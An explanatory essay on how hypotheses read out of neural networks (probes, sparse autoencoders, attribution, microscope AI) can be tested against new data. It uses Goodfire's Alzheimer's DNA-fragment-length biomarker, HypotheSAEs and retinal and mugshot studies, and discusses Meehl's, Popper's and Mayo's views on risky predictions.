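# Testing hypotheses read out of neural networks on new data and in new experiments

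## What it means to test a claim read out of a neural network

A neural network trained on scientific data can make accurate predictions without anyone knowing which patterns in the data it relies on. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of such networks to find these patterns, and sometimes they find a hypothesis about the subject the data describe, such as a disease or a region of the brain. Testing that hypothesis means checking it against the disease or the brain as well as the network.

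The company Prima Mente trained a neural network called Pleiades on human DNA. A classifier uses signals from Pleiades to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, based on fragments of DNA that circulate in their blood. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that the internal features of Pleiades with the most influence on the diagnosis tracked the length of the fragments. On that basis, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* proposes fragment length as a marker of the disease, a link that earlier research had not made. What would show that this claim is true?

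The classifier's accuracy cannot show whether fragment length is related to Alzheimer's disease. Suppose the clinics had stored the patients' blood for longer than the other participants' blood, and that storage breaks DNA into shorter pieces. Fragment length would then separate the two groups very well in that data set, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

### What researchers read out of a network

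A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers called activations. The network computes them using its weights, which are numbers fixed by training. For example, the activations in the last layer of Pleiades describe a DNA fragment, but nobody designed how they encode it. Researchers try to break activations down into features, which are directions or units inside the network that each respond to one recognisable property of the input.

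Individual neurons are mostly hard to interpret, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things (see the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The leading hypothesis for why this happens, called superposition, is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them across the same neurons, as long as each feature is active only rarely.

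A readout is anything an analyst extracts from a network's activations, weights or attributions, as opposed to its ordinary output. Four kinds are common.

A probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains on activations to see whether some property can be read from them. To look for fragment length, the analyst fits the probe to the activations for many DNA fragments of known length, then checks its predictions on other fragments. Goodfire's probes accurately recovered length and methylation (chemical tags attached to the DNA), but did less well at predicting where in the genome a fragment came from. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and not causal variables. The analyst also has to think of the property beforehand.

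A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that last requirement. It is a small, separate network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps the original model's activations to a much larger set of candidate features, only a few of which can be active at once, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those few. The analyst then names each feature after looking at which inputs activate it. The rebuilding loses information, sometimes a lot. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, and the model's performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the data used to train the SAE, which casts some doubt on the hope that they are the natural units of the network's computation.

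Attribution measures how much each input or internal feature contributed to a network's output. A common version, gradient attribution, computes how quickly the output would change as a feature's activation changes. Goodfire applied it to its SAE features and found nine that accounted for most of the disease classification, all strongly correlated with fragment length. Attribution explains a network after training, and Mengaldo (2024) notes in *Explainable AI and the Scientific Method* that such methods may give unreliable answers, or several different answers for the same prediction.

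Analysts can also synthesise an input that activates a chosen unit. They start from noise and adjust the input step by step to raise the unit's activation. With image networks the result is a picture, and the analyst guesses from it what the unit responds to.

### Microscope AI

The most ambitious plan for using readouts is microscope AI, which means studying a trained model to find out what it has learned about the world, instead of deploying it. The idea is Chris Olah's, and most readers met it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, commented that the post was "pretty accurate". He credited much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and said that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

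Hubinger illustrates the idea with Google Translate. People use it to get translations. A microscope version would be an interface that gave people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, and nobody would need the translations. The motive is safety, because many people who work on AI risk worry most about agents, systems that act in the world in pursuit of goals, and a model that people only inspect takes no actions.

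In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger described the plan in two steps. Developers train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, while using interpretability tools to verify that it isn't performing any optimisation (searching for ways to bring something about). They then use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and people base their decisions on those findings.

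Hubinger lists open problems with both steps. It may not be possible to separate modelling from optimising, since a world model that can identify the best action for an agent in a given situation probably runs some kind of optimiser to do so. Nobody knew how much work it would take to extract what a strong predictor has learned. Better human understanding may not replace what an agent could do, though Hubinger thought it might suffice where people need to make only a small number of high-quality decisions. Olah himself thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release.

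Few examples exist so far. Sharkey and colleagues list several applications, including a 2023 study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters, and another that used a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to study how faces affect judgments. Daniel Filan was more doubtful in a review he posted under Hubinger's article some years before the chess study. He wrote that go programs had changed how people play through their recommended moves and win probabilities, but he knew of no new go knowledge that had come from looking inside them. He also pointed out that synthesised images look like nothing recognisable when the search is wide enough, and took this as a sign that researchers don't understand what the units represent.

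Microscope AI depends on testing more than ordinary uses of a model do. A user can recognise a bad translation without knowing how the model works. In microscope AI, people discard the model's output and keep a belief drawn from its internals, and training never scored that belief. It could be wrong because the data were unrepresentative, the network learned an accidental pattern in them, the SAE distorted the activations, or the analyst mislabelled a feature. Olah has compared visualising a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches the observer something about the telescope and much more about the stars. He adds that a scratch on the lens is highly visible. That is true when the observer knows roughly what the sky should look like. But a readout is most valuable when it suggests something new, and then an artifact can look like a discovery until someone checks it with a different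 method.

### Three claims from one readout

The Goodfire readout supports three statements that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model's diagnosis depends mainly on features that track the length of DNA fragments in the blood. The second is that, among the 81 people whose blood the classifier trained on, fragment lengths differ between those with Alzheimer's disease and those without. The third is that fragment lengths differ between people with and without the disease in general, including people nobody has yet examined. A world claim is a statement of this third kind, which a readout suggests and which one can check without the model.

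Each claim needs a different check. To test the claim about the model, researchers intervene on the model, for example by deleting the length features and seeing whether the diagnosis gets worse. This requires no new blood samples. Sharkey and colleagues call this step validation, and it follows decomposing a network into parts and describing what the parts do. Ordinary statistics on the same 81 people are enough to test the claim about the training data, but neither check tests the claim about the world.

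A claim read out of a neural network can be true of the network and its data but false of the world. Sharkey and colleagues mention that image networks sometimes identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An analyst who read "fingers" out of such a network would be right about the network and the photographs, but wrong to conclude that fish have fingers. Everybody would catch that mistake because they know what a fish looks like, but hardly anyone knows enough about the DNA in an Alzheimer's patient's blood to catch a similar one.

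Goodfire acknowledges the gap in its write-up, where it says that interpretability shows which features drive predictions but cannot show whether they reflect the biology of the disease or artefacts of data collection. Goodfire is less careful on its promotional page, *Life Sciences*, which calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many later uses). A finding in the natural sciences is a world claim. Any support for this one comes from the test that Goodfire ran on a separate group of people, not from the probes or the SAE.

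A world claim can also be stronger or weaker. "Short fragments mark the disease" could be true because the disease changes how cells die and shed their DNA, or because some third factor is associated with both. A doctor who wants a blood test might be content with a marker that holds up in the clinic, but someone looking for a drug would want the mechanism.

In *Put it to the Test* (2025), the philosopher Florian Boge and the bioinformatician Axel Mosig distinguish methods that explain how a model works from methods that reveal which patterns in the data it exploits. They argue that we can know which patterns a model exploits without knowing how it works. In their example from particle physics, physicists trained a network to tell signal from background. Giving the network physical quantities explicitly hardly helped, but performance collapsed when the physicists statistically removed one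 such quantity from the data. So the network had already been using that information, though nobody had learned how it stored it. Boge and Mosig insist that any explanation of the world built on such a result must make testable predictions, or it remains a just-so story. They point out that testing in the usual machine-learning workflow uses only data that already exist.

### Kinds of test

Put simply, the claim is that the blood of people with Alzheimer's disease contains an unusual share of short DNA fragments. Researchers could test it in several ways, and the names for these tests overlap.

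A retrospective test uses results that already existed when the researchers made the claim. For example, they might count the short fragments in an archive of sequenced blood samples that includes diagnoses. This is quick and inexpensive, but somebody involved may have already seen the results or picked the archive because it looked promising.

Held-out data are data that the researchers used neither to form the claim nor to fit the model. They can be collected before or after the claim is made, though most held-out tests are retrospective. Goodfire's check on 25 people from a different cohort was a held-out test. Setting aside some of the original 81 people at random would have been a weaker test, because any quirks of collection and sequencing would have affected both groups. All held-out tests are open to leakage, which occurs when information about the test data reaches the model or the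 analyst before the test.

In a prospective test, researchers fix the claim before the results exist or before anyone involved can see them. They would write down which fragments count as short and how large a difference they expect, and only then recruit volunteers, draw blood and wait for diagnoses, which could take years for a slow disease. The test can also use a different kind of data. Boge and Mosig recommend a framework that Schuhmacher and colleagues proposed for medical imaging in 2022. In it, researchers combine a readout with knowledge of the field to form a hypothesis, derive what it implies for experiments of a different kind, and run those experiments.

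A blind assessment adds independent judges. For example, a group of hospitals could release the blood sequences of several hundred people but keep their diagnoses unpublished. Teams would submit predictions, and judges with no stake in the claim would score them. The diagnoses could be years old, as long as no team could see them. CASP, the recurring protein structure prediction contest, works this way.

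What a good test of any kind has to do is separate the claim from its rivals. Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of this from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, $B$ the evidence so far and $E$ a new result. The power of $H$ to explain $E$ is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E, B) - P(H \mid \text{not } E, B)}{P(H \mid E, B) + P(H \mid \text{not } E, B)}$$

The explanatory power of $H$ for $E$ ranges from 1, where $H$ explains $E$ perfectly, through 0, where $E$ is irrelevant to $H$, to −1, where $H$ would perfectly explain the absence of $E$. If a researcher would give $H$ a probability of 0.8 after seeing $E$ and 0.2 after failing to see it, the power is 0.6.

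Let $H$ be the claim that Alzheimer's disease shortens fragments and $H'$ the rival claim that longer storage does. Both explain the original data, so more data with the same storage problem would not help researchers choose between them. They need a result expected under $H$ but not under $H'$, such as shorter fragments in Alzheimer's samples when all samples spent the same time in the freezer. If the difference is still there, $H$ becomes more credible and $H'$ loses most of its credibility. The formula depends on whether evidence has already been counted, not on when it was collected.

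Exploration is the search for a claim worth making, and confirmation checks that claim against data that played no part in the search. The same data can't be used for both, because a long enough search will find something by luck. If an analyst compares 1,000 features unrelated to the disease between patients and controls, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a spurious difference, about 50 will show one. SAEs can produce far more features than that. Goodfire calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", which is exploration. Its researchers had expected methylation to dominate, and their surprise made fragment length more interesting but no more likely to be true. Mengaldo's scheme for interpretability in science also looks for possible discoveries where the model disagrees with accepted knowledge, and warns that the model's patterns may be spurious correlations that lead scientists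 to pursue the wrong explanation. He writes that scientists look for rules that also hold for observations nobody had seen when deriving them.

Researchers disagree about how much confirmation a world claim needs. Some hold that success on independent held-out data is enough. Others want the claim to yield a numerical prediction that could easily have turned out wrong. Advocates of preregistration ask for a dated, public record of the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before anyone sees the results. Critics reply that such rules, applied too early, would stifle the open-ended exploration that produces hypotheses. Still others would test only the model's outputs, arguing that a prediction that holds up is useful even if the network has been misread.

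## The view that independent held-out data are test enough

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by its performance on data it wasn't trained on, and some would judge a claim about the world the same way. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis came from a probe, a mislabelled feature or a hunch. The analyst only has to state it precisely, then check whether it holds in a fresh sample.

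The argument rests on a piece of statistics. Suppose the claim comes with a rule, such as "diagnose Alzheimer's disease when more than a certain share of the DNA fragments are short". The rule has a true accuracy $p$ in the population and a measured accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ people drawn independently from that population. If the analyst fixed the rule before seeing those people, $\hat{p}$ is an unbiased estimate of $p$, which means that it will be right on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, also limits the size of the error. For any margin $\varepsilon$,

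$$P(|\hat{p}-p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 people, the chance that the measured accuracy is wrong by 5 percentage points or more is at most $2e^{-5}$, or about 1.3 per cent. With 25 people, the same bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, and it falls to 5 per cent only for errors of about 27 points or more. Halving the margin of error at the same bound takes four times as many people.

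The formula for a test on held-out data does not include the size of the network or the length of the search. If an analyst compares 1,000 irrelevant features at a 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will show spurious differences, but only two or three of those would pass the same threshold on a fresh sample. The test also takes little effort when a suitable archive exists, and other groups can repeat it on their own samples without knowing anything about the network.

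The guarantee holds only if the new people come from the population that the claim is about, and a larger sample doesn't remove sampling bias. So the strongest version of this view requires data from a different source. The guarantee also fails if the test data overlap with the training data, or if the analyst revises the claim and tests it again on the same sample.

### Fragment length in a second cohort

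Goodfire and Prima Mente published a test of this kind in January 2026. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one DNA letter or one methyl group. The Alzheimer's classifier used more than 30 billion DNA fragments from the 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The team kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. A second network condensed Pleiades' activations into one summary for each region, then one for each person.

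After finding that the nine most influential SAE features tracked fragment length, Goodfire's researchers looked for the lengths that mattered. They plotted the activations in three dimensions and saw that fragments of increasing length lie along a U-shaped curve. The curvature stood out at lengths with a known biological meaning, such as 167 base pairs, the length of DNA wrapped around one nucleosome (a protein spool) plus a short linker. They used the curve to choose size ranges for the next step.

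They then replaced the network with a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a few variables into a probability. The 2,478 candidate variables were seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments below a certain size, for each of 354 regions. To reduce technical differences between batches of samples, the researchers replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. They drew 100 random resamples of the training group, selected variables in each, and kept the eleven that were selected at least 90 times.

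The researchers tested this classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly how laboratories had handled the samples. They built comparison classifiers in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types had shed the DNA. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

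| Variables in the classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result weakly supports the claim. The interval for fragment length only just excludes chance performance, and it overlaps widely with the intervals for methylation and cell types, so the evidence that length generalises better than they do is only suggestive. One person can also change the score a lot. If the group had consisted of 12 patients and 13 controls, there would have been 156 patient–control pairs to rank, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would have lowered the AUROC by 0.08.

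Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), about the same as guessing. This result counts against the idea that the classifier detects ill health or neurodegeneration in general. It doesn't rule out an artefact, since a quirk in how clinics handled Alzheimer's samples might not affect Parkinson's samples.

The value of the test depends on what the researchers had settled before they opened the second cohort. They selected the 11 variables using the training group alone, so the search through 2,478 candidates can't have inflated the 0.78. But Goodfire doesn't report when it opened the OPTIMA data, or whether it had already chosen the seven summaries, the conversion to ranks and the combinations of variables. The conversion to ranks matters most because it is meant to make cohorts comparable, and researchers are most likely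 to notice that they need such a step after a classifier has failed on a second cohort. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outsiders can't check without a dated record. The combined score of 0.84 needs the most caution, because it is the best of six results on the same 25 people.

Goodfire concedes that the sample is small and covers a limited range of people and places, and that the result needs testing in larger and more diverse cohorts. OPTIMA is itself an Oxford study. Some of the selected regions lie near known risk genes for Alzheimer's disease, but Goodfire says that further work must test whether the regions regulate those genes and whether they help cause the disease.

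In January the company said that validation in larger cohorts was under way. Goodfire's page for prospective customers, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, mentions experimental validation and a forthcoming publication. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades is part of an ongoing clinical study at 15 sites in the UK and that the model has an 89 per cent success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. That figure measures the model's output and doesn't test the claim about fragment length. No larger test of that claim seems to have come out by early October 2026.

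### Hypotheses about text

Held-out tests are much more powerful when data are plentiful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a three-step method for finding properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline.

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The researchers train an SAE on these embeddings, which gives them about a thousand features.
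2. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. They adjust the penalty until exactly as many features remain as they want hypotheses, for example 20.
3. They show a large language model texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that activate it weakly, and ask for a phrase that separates the two groups, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". They repeat this several times and keep the phrase that best predicts the feature's activity on further texts.

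The phrase is the hypothesis, and it is a world claim, because a reader can check whether a headline mentions surprise without using the SAE. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much predictive power is lost between the feature and the phrase. Let $S$ be the gap in the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. Then

$$S(\text{phrase}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \delta$$

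Here $\delta$ measures how badly the phrase matches the feature. For a feature that is rarely active, $\delta$ is roughly 1 minus the lower of two rates: how often the feature is active when the phrase applies, and how often the phrase applies when the feature is active. If both rates are 0.95 and the feature separates outcomes by 0.20, the phrase must separate them by at least about 0.15. In practice, phrases matched features less closely. Their average score was 0.84, which would put $\delta$ at 0.16 or more, and few of the gaps the team found in headlines were larger than that. The theorem explains why the method should work, but it guarantees little about any single hypothesis, so the evidence for it has to come from the held-out texts.

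Movva and colleagues ran the method on three public data sets: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown at random to different readers, Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, labelled by party. They set aside about 4,400, 10,000 and 12,000 items respectively. They wrote 20 hypotheses for each data set from the remaining texts, and only then used a language model to mark which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it still helped to predict the outcome in a regression containing all 20, so a near-duplicate of another hypothesis would tend to fail. Because 20 tests give 20 chances of a fluke, they divided the usual 5 per cent threshold by 20.

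Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed. The team gave three rival methods the same task. NLParam, which interprets the units of a network trained to predict the outcome, had 24 successes. BERTopic, which groups texts by topic, had 23, and HypoGeniC, which has a language model propose hypotheses from examples, had 20. The difference was largest for headlines, where HypotheSAEs had 15 successes and no rival had more than five. HypotheSAEs processed the speeches in 18 minutes for $1.29. The researchers let the rivals use up to 50 times as much computing time and money as HypotheSAEs, but the two that rely most on language models still received at most 20,000 training texts, a tenth of the Yelp reviews.

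Much of the gain seems to come from the SAE. When Movva and colleagues removed it and kept the other steps, the best variant produced 30 successes. Three researchers in computational science rated the successful hypotheses for headlines and speeches, and by majority vote found 24 of 30 helpful and 29 of 30 interpretable. The method also improved on earlier work, as all 15 successful headline hypotheses still predicted clicks after the team accounted for five hypotheses from a previous study of the same data.

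This is about the strongest case for held-out data, and it still supports less than it seems to. The team split the data itself, so readers have to trust that nobody looked at the held-out texts early. The held-out headlines come from the same website as the training headlines, so the test supports claims about Upworthy's readers but doesn't show whether those claims hold on other sites. Large samples also let weak effects pass. Taken alone, each successful headline hypothesis had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. The random assignment of headlines shows that the wording caused the difference in clicks, but not which property of the wording did.

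Later work has tried to depend less on a single data set. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can account for other variables they name. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE that other researchers had already trained on outside text, so the features exist before anyone opens the data under study. The analyst then tests many of them, with formal corrections for multiple testing.

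### Earlier studies with sealed samples

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) appeared before either of these studies and sealed its held-out data more strictly. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant before trial. From the face alone, the network reached an AUROC of only 0.625, but judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of its predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. Race, age and the facial traits that psychologists already knew about explained only part of this.

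To find out what else the network relied on, the economists used a second network to generate artificial faces, then altered each face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. They left the interpretation to paid participants, because researchers might see their own ideas in the images. The participants looked at pairs of altered faces and guessed which one the network rated as more likely to be jailed. They were right about half the time at first, and 67 per cent of the time after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40 per cent said how well-groomed the person was. In a new round with grooming held constant, participants named a second trait, a heavy face. Other participants rated the real mug shots for both traits, and judges had jailed defendants less often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Jailing rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between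 the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heaviness, more than the 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported their main results on another 9,604. They expected to run many models on those cases while writing the article, which could make their results look better than they were, a problem they call "researcher overfitting". So they locked away a further 19,009 cases and didn't touch them until the journal had accepted the article. Each defendant appeared in only one of the three groups. The locked sample included all the usable cases from the last six months, when judges jailed 15 per cent of defendants, compared with 23 per cent in the training data. When they repeated their analyses on the locked cases, a few coefficients for already known factors changed, but they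 describe the core findings as "qualitatively similar".

Few readouts have faced a better-guarded held-out test, but this study doesn't treat it as sufficient for its main question, which is what causes judges to jail people. It says that causality "can only be known after causal testing", which was beyond its scope. It does include a small experiment in which people played the judge and saw faces that the researchers had randomly altered. The participants were more likely to jail the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. Slides for the 2026 summer institute of the NBER, the US National Bureau of Economic Research, similarly present this study and HypotheSAEs as ways to discover what to measure, and leave the later analysis to economists' conventional methods.

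Medical researchers had already tested models on more than one new sample. Ophthalmologists can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but networks can. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians trained a model that reached an AUROC of 0.93 on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health database, though nobody knew which differences between male and female retinas it was using. Its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on 252 photographs from an eye hospital, and it did much worse on eyes with disease at the centre of the retina.

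Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained their own network to recognise sex, studied images that highlighted the regions it relied on, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They tested all 14 on an independent data set and found significant differences between men and women for nine. When they tested those nine on another new data set, five held up, including longer and more branched vessels in men.

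Four of the nine hypotheses that had passed a test on independent data therefore failed the next one. Some may have been flukes, which are fairly likely when researchers test 14 hypotheses at once, and others may have been real differences that the last data set was too small to show. Either way, passing one test on held-out data was a weaker guarantee than it looked. The team also trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features. The ophthalmologists had been guessing before the training and did significantly better afterwards.

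## The view that a claim must forecast a number that could prove wrong

Hypotheses that pass held-out tests often predict only a direction, such as that men have longer blood vessels in the retina than women, or that judges jail well-groomed defendants less often. Some philosophers and psychologists think that checking only the direction is a weak test, however many people it includes. They want researchers to use the claim to forecast a number that would probably be wrong if the claim were false. This is called a risky prediction.

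The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He argued that no number of successes can prove a general theory, because the next observation may contradict it, but a failed prediction can refute it. He concluded that scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. In *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo explains that Popper didn't think scientists were looking for probable hypotheses. The more a theory rules out, the less probable it is before anyone tests it, and Popper put the probability of universal theories at zero. For example, the claim that Alzheimer's disease changes something in the blood is almost certainly true and of little use. A claim that patients have a third more DNA fragments shorter than 147 base pairs is worth testing because it could easily be false.

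### Why a forecast of direction is easy to pass

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) noticed in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that better measurement has opposite effects in physics and psychology. A physical theory usually predicts a value. As instruments improve, the margin of error around the measured value shrinks, and a wrong theory becomes more likely to fail. Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another, and they test this by trying to reject the null hypothesis that there is no such difference. Better instruments or more participants let them detect smaller differences, so a wrong theory becomes more likely to pass.

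This happens because the null hypothesis is almost never exactly true. Two groups of people that differ in one way also differ slightly in many others, and these differences are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. Meehl imagined drawing a theory from one urn and an experiment from another, with no connection between them. The two groups in the experiment nearly always differ, so the theory gets the direction of the difference right half the time. If the experiment is sensitive enough to detect any difference, a worthless theory passes half the time.

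Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, calls real but uninformative correlations the crud factor. He and David Lykken compared 45 facts, such as birth order, religion and hobbies, about 57,000 high school seniors surveyed in Minnesota. Of the 990 pairs of facts, 92 per cent had a statistically significant relationship. Chance alone would make only about 5 per cent significant. Only children, for example, were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist, and one could probably invent several explanations for that.

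The crud factor matters in ordinary samples too. Suppose that traits correlate at 0.30 on average, and that a psychologist picks a theory, two traits and a direction at random. People above and below the median on the first trait will differ on the second by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). With 37 people in each group, a typical number in the journals Meehl looked through, her test will detect that difference 64 per cent of the time. The direction she picked is right in half of those cases, so a theory with no truth in it passes about one time in three, although readers who see a 5 per cent threshold may expect one in 20.

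Meehl thought the crud factor arguably affects biology as well. People with Alzheimer's disease probably differ from healthy people of the same age in medication, weight and sleep, and any of these might affect the DNA in their blood. A large enough study would almost certainly find some difference in the length of the DNA fragments. Even if the disease itself had no effect on fragment length, patients would have the shorter fragments about half the time.

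Meehl's argument is weaker for experiments that randomly assign people to groups, although Lykken thought Meehl conceded too much there. Meehl also exempted purely practical generalisations, so the crud factor doesn't count against a marker that only has to help with diagnosis.

### How much a risky forecast adds

In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl compares theories to weather forecasts. Nobody is impressed by a theory that correctly predicts rain next April. A theory that names the five days on which it will rain is more interesting, and one that also predicts how much will fall on each would be hard to dismiss. The more specific the forecast, the less likely it is to come true by luck.

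A well-known example is the solar eclipse of 1919, which Mayo discusses in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2015). Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun bends starlight passing close to its edge by 1.75 arc-seconds, or about 0.0005 of a degree. The astronomers wanted to decide whether the sun doesn't bend light, bends it by the 0.87 arc-seconds derivable from Newton's theory, or bends it by the amount Einstein predicted. A forecast only that light bends towards the sun could not have separated Einstein from Newton, because both theories predict it. Measurements from two of the telescopes were 1.98 and 1.61 arc-seconds.

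Meehl proposed an index to measure this kind of success, which the cognitive scientist Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, writes as the product of two terms:

$$C = \left(1-\frac{\text{deviation}}{\text{range}}\right)\times\left(1-\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{range}}\right)$$

The range is the spread of values that were plausible beforehand, the tolerance is the width of the interval the theory allows, and the deviation is how far the result falls outside that interval. Suppose a theory forecasts that a person's IQ will be between 111 and 114, when scores from 55 to 145 are plausible, and the person scores 118. The deviation is 4 points, the tolerance is 3 and the range is 90, so the index is about 0.92. Another theory forecasts only that the person will score above 100. That forecast is correct, but it allows half the range, so its index is 0.5.

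Meehl considered the index rough and tentative. It measures how risky a theory's forecast was and how close it came, but it has a serious flaw, because it doesn't subtract what guessing would have achieved. If every score in the range were equally likely, forecasting one score at random would earn an average index of about 0.67, which is also higher than the index for the correct forecast of direction.

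The likelihood ratio does make that comparison. It is the chance of passing the test if the claim is true, divided by the chance of passing if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, one multiplies the odds of the claim before the test by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. Take a claim with a 5 per cent probability, which may be generous for one feature out of thousands. Its odds are 0.05 to 0.95. Researchers forecast an interval that covers a tenth of the plausible range, and if the claim is true, the result will fall inside it 90 per cent of the time. If the claim is false and the result could be anywhere in the range, it will fall inside 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9, and

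$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 9 \approx 0.47$$

Odds of 0.47 to 1 correspond to a probability of 32 per cent.

| Forecast | Passes if true | Passes if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 9% | 1.0% |
| A tenth of the plausible range | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% | 0.6% |

About four independent correct forecasts of direction would raise the probability as much as one correct forecast with the narrow interval. A second independent correct forecast with a narrow interval would raise the probability to 81 per cent.

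The 10 per cent is the weakest figure in this calculation. It comes from assuming that a false claim is equally likely to lead to any result in the range. But small effects are much more common than large ones, so predicting a narrow interval around a small effect is not very risky. If a rival explanation predicts the same interval, the likelihood ratio against that rival is 1, however narrow the interval.

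Mayo follows Popper in not assigning probabilities to theories. She asks how severely a test has probed a claim. A claim passes a severe test when the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false. In the table, a false claim would have failed the interval test 90 per cent of the time and the direction test only half the time. A Bayesian and a follower of Popper would therefore both prefer the interval test.

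### How many people a forecast needs

A narrow forecast is only useful if the study can measure the result precisely. For a classifier, this depends mainly on the number of people in each group. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. With $n_P$ patients, $n_C$ controls and an AUROC of $A$, it is

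$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_P-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_C-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_P\,n_C}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random patients both rank above one random control, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random patient ranks above two random controls. They appear in the formula because the pairs that make up an AUROC are not independent. If one patient has an unusually low score, every pair that includes that patient is more likely to be ranked wrongly. When the individual scores aren't available, analysts approximate $Q_1$ as $A/(2-A)$. For $Q_2$, the statistics software company GraphPad gives the approximation $2A^2/(1+A)$.

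Goodfire's fragment-length classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people. For that value, $Q_1$ is 0.64 and $Q_2$ is 0.68. The table shows the standard error for different group sizes, and the margin on either side of the measured AUROC that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time.

| People in each group | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.096 | ±0.19 |
| 25 | 0.066 | ±0.13 |
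| 50 | 0.046 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | 0.033 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 0.023 | ±0.05 |

The first row gives an interval from 0.59 to 0.97, close to the 0.56 to 0.95 that Goodfire reported.

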